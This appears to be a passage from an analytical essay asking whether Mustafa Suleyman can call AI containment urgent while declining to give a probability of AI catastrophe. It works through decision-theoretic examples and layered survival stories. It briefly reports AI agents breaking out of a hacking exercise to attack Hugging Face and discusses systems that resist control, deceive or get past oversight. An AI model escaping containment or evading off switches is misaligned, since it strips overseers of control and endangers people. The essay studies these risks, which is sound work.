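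This warning is conditional, so it is compatible with almost any overall estimate. If Suleyman were certain that Anthropic's method leads to disaster and gave the industry a one in five chance of adopting it, his probability of disaster would be at least 20 per cent. If he put the chance of adoption at one in a hundred, this route would add only about 1 percentage point. He also sounded surer in the essay than he did elsewhere. TecnoAndroid reports him conceding that its central claim, that a model taught to think it has rights may be harder to switch off, is a hypothesis that researchers still have to test. The phrase "will have a disastrous impact" is too confident for a claim that depends on an untested hypothesis.

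### Has he refused to give a number?

In none of these exchanges does anyone ask Suleyman for his own p(doom). Noah came closest, with his "not 0%", and moved on. It is therefore wrong, or at least premature, to say that Suleyman has refused to give a figure. He has never volunteered one, and the record on the other three responses is mixed:

| Occasion | Did he call numbers unhelpful? | Did he object to tone or labels? | Did he deny the danger? |
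|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours podcast, 2023 | No | Yes, to "optimist" and "pessimist" and to talk of superintelligence | Only that models of the time might run away |
| Essay, November 2025 | No | Yes, to "boom and doom" | No |
| Conversation with Trevor Noah, 2025 | No | Mildly, to cynicism | No, he called it "very, very real" |
| Interview on Hubinger's estimate, 14 September 2026 | Yes | No | No |
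| CNBC interview, 18 September 2026 | No | No, he defended the warnings | No |

His reputation for dismissing p(doom) depends largely on five words about one man's estimate. He may well think the same of all such estimates, since "frame" suggests that he objects to the type of claim rather than to this one figure. But he could also have meant that people should worry about losing control of AI, which may happen without anyone dying, instead of focusing on extinction. One could find out by asking him for the probability of a defined outcome by a given date and seeing whether he declines.

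Someone did ask Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, which Suleyman co-founded, for a probability. "It's not zero," she told Royle in August 2026. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." "Not zero" conveys little by itself, because it covers both Yampolskiy's estimate and one in a billion. But Ibrahim takes the risk seriously. She signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that people should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war, and she said it would be irresponsible not to talk about it.

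Ibrahim is also more consistent than Suleyman. When Royle asked her about Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, she was as sceptical of it as of percentages for doom, because she doesn't think anyone can really predict what the future will look like. Suleyman is willing to predict the benefits. He told Noah that energy could be 10 to 100 times cheaper by 2045, that solar panels would probably fall to a fifth of their price within ten years, and that a world of "genuine infinite abundance" was possible by 2065. He also expects mass job losses within 20 years. He expects the technical means to make a pandemic-grade pathogen to be available within the next few years, but he doesn't estimate the chance that someone will use them.

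### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Suleyman's timetable has barely changed. In 2023 he expected AI with its own agenda to become a legitimate concern in eight to twelve years (2031 to 2035). In 2025 he told Noah that a system with all four dangerous abilities might be beyond ordinary means of control in five to ten years (2030 to 2035). The two descriptions differ a little, but the dates alone give no reason to think he had become more frightened.

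His view of what people should say in public has changed much more. He told Noah he had "long said" that recursive self-improvement was the riskiest aspect of AI development, and he did name it as a red line in a 2023 interview. But in that interview he also gave it as an example of what baffled officials and made them stop listening, and he advised people to avoid that side of things. By September 2026 he was talking on American business television about AI that resists control.

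Events explain much of this. In 2023 he called it a distraction to imagine a model getting out of the box. Less than three years later, OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking part in a hacking exercise, and he had rejected a different scenario, in which training alone produces a sudden escape. But the incident was close enough to it that an honest person would talk differently afterwards, and Financial Express quotes him saying that controlling such systems would be "a really, really big challenge for us".

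Suleyman's job has also changed. He once thought superintelligence was a distraction, but he now runs a programme with the word in its name, so he can't easily tell officials to ignore the subject. Warnings about runaway AI also help to promote humanist AI, so his greater willingness to talk about the danger is weak evidence that he thinks it has grown.

Suleyman expressed both hope and fear about AI in November 2026. On the 18th, Microsoft's AI magazine, The Humanist Review, published *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari about a future of vastly greater intelligence. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman told Axios that if developers couldn't align such an intelligence, they should stop entirely.

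## Can he call containment urgent and still decline to estimate the risk?

Suleyman's statements amount to three claims. The first is that containment is urgent. In September 2026 he told Reuters that controlling a superintelligence would be "the greatest challenge that we face in the 21st century", as Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026) reports. The second, which he made in reply to Hubinger's estimate, is that a numerical probability of doom doesn't help. He also suggests that alarmism does harm because frightened people look away. He holds this third view least firmly, since it follows from the pessimism-aversion trap in his book, but he defended other AI leaders' warnings on CNBC.

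These claims are consistent if they could all be true at once, and one example shows that they could. A ferry captain enters fog in a channel that she knows has rocks. She has to slow down now because the ship takes a mile to stop. She can't say how likely she is to hit a rock, but she would slow down whether the chance was 1 per cent or 20. She also avoids the word "drown" in her announcement, because panicked passengers might all crowd to one side of the deck.

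But slowing down delays her by only half an hour. If the only precaution were to cancel every crossing until spring, and the islanders relied on her for food and medicine, it would matter a great deal whether the chance was 1 per cent or 20. Similarly, Suleyman's claims are easy to reconcile while containment requires little sacrifice, but less so as it requires more.

### Reasons not to give a number

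The best reason to decline is that some probabilities are much less certain than others, and a single figure doesn't show this. In a 1961 example by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing a red ball is exactly a third, but the chance of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two thirds. Someone who answers "a third" for both colors gives the same number for a chance she knows and one she has guessed.

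Some philosophers and statisticians therefore describe an opinion with a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability. In the December 2025 Bloomberg interview, as Movistar Plus+ transcribes it, Suleyman said that the industry's version of superintelligence comes with "a great deal of risk" and that it was "very uncertain" how anyone would contain and align it. A range of, say, 1 to 40 per cent would express that view better than 10 per cent would. But a range is still an estimate, so his uncertainty is only a reason to refuse a single figure.

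If Suleyman means that AI is the century's most dangerous problem, he must have some estimate of the risk. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes AIRO, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. They put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 per cent. AI is more than half of the total danger if its figure is just under 5 per cent, but most of the danger lies elsewhere if it is 1 per cent. Suleyman could reply that by "greatest challenge" he meant the most difficult one, a claim that needs no probabilities.

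A second reason is that p(doom) may be the probability of the wrong event. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people fairly free in their private lives. It counts all but the last as doom. If Suleyman is mostly worried about the loss of control, people would learn little about that risk from a figure like Hubinger's, which is for the death of everyone.

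Even an accurate forecast of the right event can leave out what people need to know. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want but didn't think about what form it would take. Much of it turned out to be in laptops and games consoles. A government that knew the probability of an AI catastrophe was 10 per cent would still not know whether to guard against engineered viruses or runaway agents.

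The risk is also hard to estimate because it depends on what people do. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and by the societies that govern it, according to The News International. It would be strange to treat a smoker's estimate of the probability that she will quit like a weather forecast, because she decides whether to quit. Suleyman is in the same position when asked whether Microsoft will build an uncontrollable system.

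Suleyman's position in relation to the rest of the industry is different from hers. In 2023 he defended Inflection's work by saying the models would be just as likely to appear if he stayed out. If that is right, most of the danger doesn't depend on him, and he can estimate it as an outsider would.

The claim that fear paralyses people has the weakest support. His evidence for it in the book is mostly a seminar, a slide show and a pizza dinner. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled more than a hundred papers on messages that try to frighten people into acting. The messages generally worked, especially when they also told people what they could do, and the researchers found no conditions under which they backfired. But the studies measured ordinary people's attitudes and behaviour, and executives with a product to sell might react differently.

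The events of September 2026 don't look like paralysis either, since Amodei published his plan for slowing down three days after Hubinger's figure became news. Nobody can tell how much the figure contributed to that, but it didn't stop people from talking.

The objection is right only that a frightening number should come with something to do about it. Suleyman followed that advice when he spoke to the BBC that month. According to NDTV Profit's *'Everybody Must Be Aligned'*, he said people's concern was reasonable but that there were practical steps to keep AI in check. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, contrasted his comments with the "histrionics" of some AI companies.

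### With containment and without it

An ordinary p(doom) depends partly on whether people will manage to contain AI. If q is the chance that they do, then:

p(doom) = q × (probability with containment) + (1 − q) × (probability without containment)

Suppose Anna thinks the probability of doom is 20 per cent without containment and 2 per cent with it, and that governments have an even chance of achieving containment. Her p(doom) is 11 per cent. Ben thinks the probability is 11 per cent with or without containment. They would give the same answer in a survey, but only Anna has a reason to support containment.

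Now suppose Anna loses faith in governments and cuts their chance of success to one in ten. Her p(doom) rises to about 18 per cent, although she has learnt nothing new about AI. The benefit of containing it is still 18 percentage points, the difference between 20 and 2. A case for containment depends on this difference, which nobody can work out from p(doom) alone. Cappelen and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to decisions than the overall figure.

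The urgency of containment depends on how much danger waiting would add. Suppose containment would halve the danger if it began now, but remove only a quarter of it if it began in five years, because by then the technology would be cheap and widespread. If the danger is 4 per cent, acting now removes 2 percentage points and acting later removes 1, so waiting adds 1 percentage point of danger. Someone who thinks the danger is 4 per cent can therefore consistently call containment more urgent than someone who thinks it is 40 per cent but expects containment to be just as easy in five years. Suleyman's argument in *The Coming Wave* is largely about the effect of waiting, since he says the path gets narrower as technology spreads.

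### How precise an estimate has to be

How much we need to know about the probability depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p without precautions. A precaution that costs c and removes a share r of the danger saves r × p × L on average, so it is worth taking when p is greater than c/(rL).

Suppose, for illustration, that doom would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and that a measure such as putting an agent's off switch on a separate machine would take 1 unit and halve the probability of doom, p. The measure is worth taking if p is more than 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2 per cent. Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Hubinger disagree about the danger, but their estimates are all at least 50 times higher than that, so they could install the switch without first agreeing on p(doom).

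Halting the development of advanced AI costs 300, because people lose the medicines and cheaper energy it would have brought, and removes 90 per cent of the danger. This is better than doing nothing only if p is more than 300/900, or about 33 per cent. The total expected cost is 300 + 100p with the halt and 1 + 500p with the cheap measure, so the halt is better than the cheap measure only if 400p is more than 299, or p is above about 75 per cent.

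| Measure | Cost | Share of the danger removed | Better than doing nothing if p is above | Better than the cheap measure if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap measure | 1 | 50% | 0.2% | |
| Halt | 300 | 90% | 33% | 75% |

On these figures, someone who thinks the danger is 20 per cent should support the cheap measure and oppose the halt, while someone who agrees with Roman Yampolskiy should support the halt. A government needs at least a rough estimate of the danger to choose between them, and calling containment "urgent" doesn't provide one.

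A probability estimate wouldn't be enough, though, because the size of the loss matters just as much. If a catastrophe is ten times worse, perhaps because it also prevents the lives of future generations, the halt becomes better than the cheap measure once the probability reaches about 7.5 per cent. Two people who both accept Hubinger's 10 per cent could therefore disagree about whether to halt. This also supports Suleyman's position, because they would be arguing about how bad a catastrophe would be, and exchanging probabilities wouldn't settle that.

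The cost of a measure also has to include the harm it might do. If a system for inspecting everybody's computers has a 5 per cent chance of producing the surveillance state that Suleyman fears, and the loss from that would be 400, the system's expected cost is 20 more than its budget shows.

This method can handle imprecise probabilities. If Suleyman's range is 1 to 40 per cent, all of it is above the threshold for the cheap measure and below the 75 per cent threshold for the halt, so he can decide on both without narrowing it. He may need a narrower range to decide on measures in between. For example, one that costs 20 and removes 60 per cent of the danger is better than the cheap measure only if p is above 19 per cent, which is in the middle of his range.

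Much of what Suleyman asks for would require a larger sacrifice than an off switch. Customers would pay for highly autonomous agents, so a company that refuses to build them gives up substantial revenue and some real benefits. He told Albergotti that the tradeoff would be very tough. If it is, he needs a narrower estimate of the risk than he needs for the off switch, or some rule for choosing without an estimate.

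### What "proven safe" would have to mean

The December 2025 pledge was to stop work on a system that could run away until it is proven safe. This rule sets a standard of proof rather than relying on a probability estimate, which can be sensible when the probability is very uncertain.

Suppose that finishing a particular system would bring 5 units of benefit and losing control of it would do 1,000 units of harm. Finishing it is worthwhile if the chance of losing control is below 0.5 per cent, but the engineers can say only that the chance is between 0.1 and 5 per cent. A company that carries on unless someone shows that the system is dangerous would finish it, because the chance could be as low as 0.1 per cent, while a company that stops until someone shows that it is safe would stop, because the chance could be as high as 5 per cent. The second company doesn't need a more exact estimate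 to decide. Suleyman's pledge is the second kind of rule, and it is the best evidence that he isn't just avoiding the question.

But the second company still needs the 0.5 per cent. Without it, the engineers could bring the top of the range down from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and still not know whether they could start again. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise either.

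"Proven" can't mean certain. TechRadar contrasts containment with mathematics, where researchers can check whether an AI's conclusions are correct. They will now have to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician believes he found with an unreleased version of Claude. No such proof can guarantee that a resourceful AI system will respect every restriction on it. Amodei wrote in his November essay that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though he thought the right choices could make them very small. A pledge that demanded certainty would permanently ban any system that could run away. Suleyman may want that, but then he shouldn't be promising his employer a superintelligence of that kind.

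Other industries have turned similar words into numbers. Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion for each hour of flight. Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, so they calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts, which they know from long experience. AI developers have no comparable records, so Microsoft couldn't simply copy the method. It could still publish its target level of risk and the evidence it would accept that it had met the target.

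A standard can also work without a number. Judges generally avoid turning "beyond reasonable doubt" into a percentage, and criminal courts still work. This is partly because the people who bring the charge don't decide the verdict, the defence can challenge the evidence, and the losing side can usually appeal. Under Microsoft's pledge, the company both presents the evidence and gives the verdict. Suleyman needs either a number or an outside judge, and at present he has neither.

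### What a developer avoids by staying silent

Critics can also object that Suleyman, by declining to give a figure, avoids having to defend one. When an Anthropic safety researcher says that the chance of everyone dying is over 10 per cent, anybody can ask why he works for a company that builds the technology. Nobody can ask Suleyman that question in the same form. If his estimate doubled in a year, nobody could notice the change or ask what Microsoft did in response.

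Suleyman has a partial answer. He told Herrera that he wants laboratories to disclose to responsible third parties how capable their models are, and a test of what a model can do gives an inspector more to check than a chief executive's guess about the risk. A published estimate can also mislead people. If a company announced a p(doom) of 0.1 per cent, it would reassure people who had no way of checking the figure, and that might be worse than giving no estimate.

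Disclosure doesn't fully answer the objection. Capability tests might show that an agent can break into a protected computer one time in five, but only the company can say how much danger it will accept in order to sell the agent. Similarly, people who live near a chemical plant want to know both what is in the tanks and what chance of an explosion the owners consider acceptable.

Critics can also say that Suleyman already relies on an estimate of the risk when he chooses how fast to go. He told Fortune (2025) that developers should go "as fast as possible" without causing harm. Suppose that developing AI a year faster would do 20 units of good and that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. Going faster then makes sense only if it raises the probability of catastrophe by less than 2 percentage points. Someone who understands those stakes and still speeds up is acting as if he believed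 the increase was smaller than that.

Suleyman's conduct at Microsoft puts a rough limit on how much danger he thinks the company adds, but not on his p(doom). He might, for example, put the risk at 30 per cent whatever Microsoft does, and think that its speed adds almost nothing. His 2023 defence of Inflection suggests something like this.

He might also reply that people choose speeds without calculating, as drivers do when they slow down in the rain without knowing the odds of a crash. But drivers have learned from skids and near misses over thousands of journeys, and nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence. According to TechRadar, Suleyman has called safety and alignment "the only thing that matters". If he meant that literally, no benefit could justify any danger, and Microsoft would have to stop now. It hasn't stopped, so he must be weighing the benefits against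 the danger.

His own warnings cause him more difficulty. In his September 2026 essay against Anthropic, he wrote that controlling an AI that believes it may be conscious and has rights "may well be impossible", according to CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*. He told the BBC that careless development could create a "silicon species" that competes with people for resources. Someone who read only these statements and Hubinger's could easily think Suleyman was more frightened than Hubinger.

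He can fairly say that these warnings are more useful than a percentage because they include a cause and a remedy. If developers stop training models to think that they might have rights, this danger falls. But Hubinger gives a figure and also identifies a cause, in research on deceptive models. Suleyman's phrase "may well be" is also a judgement of probability, but a vaguer one. According to Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert forecasters are so vague that nobody can hold them to account. If superintelligence proves easy to control, Hubinger's figure will look too high, while Suleyman can say he only thought control might well be impossible.

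### An estimate from survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues offer the most direct reply to the idea that nobody can estimate the danger sensibly. They ask how humanity might survive advanced AI, and find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science turns out to be too hard, and nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
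- Oversight: some of these systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

They treat these as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. To estimate the probability, they take the chance that the first layer fails, multiply it by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. The paper works through several imaginary people:

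| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the probability of doom is at least 5 per cent. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance that one of the plateaus saves us. To keep the probability of doom below 5 per cent, she has to believe that alignment or oversight would work more than three times in four in the remaining 20 per cent of cases. They doubt this, partly because companies will train AI workers to serve them against their competitors, and partly because any off switch has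 some chance of failing, which adds up over thousands of years.

Suleyman has commented on every layer, which makes the method awkward for him. He expects AI to match people at most professional work soon, so he can't have much faith in a technical plateau. He wrote that containment was not possible in our current world, which leaves only a small chance of a lasting ban. If he gives the plateau 5 per cent, the ban 10 per cent, and alignment and oversight each a 50 per cent chance of working, his p(doom) is about 21 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, he would have to think that alignment and oversight would each work almost 90 per cent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about controlling such systems. These numbers are guesses, but he could easily replace them with his own.

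He could also reasonably object to the method. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, while Suleyman's forecasts rarely go beyond a few decades, so his figure for his own lifetime could be much lower. The result also depends on the number of survival stories. Adding a fifth with a 50 per cent chance would halve every estimate in the table without any new evidence about AI. And the philosophers' percentages come from judgement, so multiplying them can't make them more reliable.

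Estimating the risk layer by layer can make the result less precise. The paper describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each of four layers between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance of working. Multiplying the chances of failure puts his probability of doom between 32 and 81 per cent. (The paper gives 24 per cent as the lower figure, apparently by mistake, since 0.75 to the fourth power is about 0.32.) His range for each layer is 20 points wide, but the combined range is nearly 50. On the made-up figures used earlier, that range settles the case for the cheap measure but not for the halt, because the 75 per cent threshold falls inside it.

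The list of survival stories is probably more useful than the total probability, because each story calls for different work. Someone counting on oversight should fund tools for detecting and disabling dangerous systems, while someone counting on a ban should be talking to governments. Suleyman could say which layers he is counting on without multiplying their probabilities, and that would tell people more about his programme than a p(doom) would.

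The paper also suggests that a period without accidents can be dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues think that a worldwide ban would need wide agreement that AI threatens humanity, and that an accident may be the most likely way to get it. In their scenario, a powerful AI system could destroy a small city in 2030, but a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans the research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since accidents do harm, but they want safety researchers to make better use of accidents and near misses.

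Suleyman's plan needs the same kind of agreement, because rival governments will sign the treaties he wants only if they think the danger is large. Calling the danger urgent won't persuade a finance minister who hears that word every day. If Suleyman rejects the percentages, he needs another way to show her how large it is. His best so far is probably to point to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

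### Yudkowsky's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky also rejects p(doom), though he takes the danger very seriously. He is a founder of the field of AI safety and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. In a 2008 essay, *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, he advised against using non-numerical procedures to produce numerical probabilities, because the results look more exact than the thinking behind them. He has also complained that people trade p(doom) figures at parties. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

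Yudkowsky's example shows that a person can reject the number and still take the danger very seriously, but it helps Suleyman less than it might appear to. The exact figure doesn't matter to Yudkowsky's decision because he is so sure of disaster that any figure he could honestly give would be far above the threshold for a halt. The cheap measure didn't need an exact figure either, because almost any estimate was high enough to justify it. The size of the danger matters most to someone who, like Suleyman, thinks the danger is serious and that building superintelligence is still worthwhile.

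Yudkowsky's question also has problems. "Policy" could mean a law in one country, a treaty or a decision by a few laboratories. Several measures might be enough together even if none would be alone. And most measures make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, so anyone who answers still has to consider probability, by deciding what chance of extinction would count as having prevented it.

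Still, Suleyman could learn something from the question, because he hasn't said which of his ten steps must be in place before Microsoft builds a system that could run away. If working treaties are one of them, for example, Microsoft may have to wait decades. If they aren't, he should explain what would protect people in the meantime.

He could also make forecasts that people can check. Harford points out that setting a deadline and waiting, the usual way to test a forecast, doesn't work well for the end of the world. But the AIRO project also covers smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and we may learn something about larger ones from them. Suleyman could do the same for his own products by stating the chance that, during 2027, an MAI agent will use access nobody gave it, or that one will ignore an instruction to stop. By January 2028 people would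 know whether it had happened, and after a few years of such forecasts they would know how far to trust his judgement about things nobody can check.
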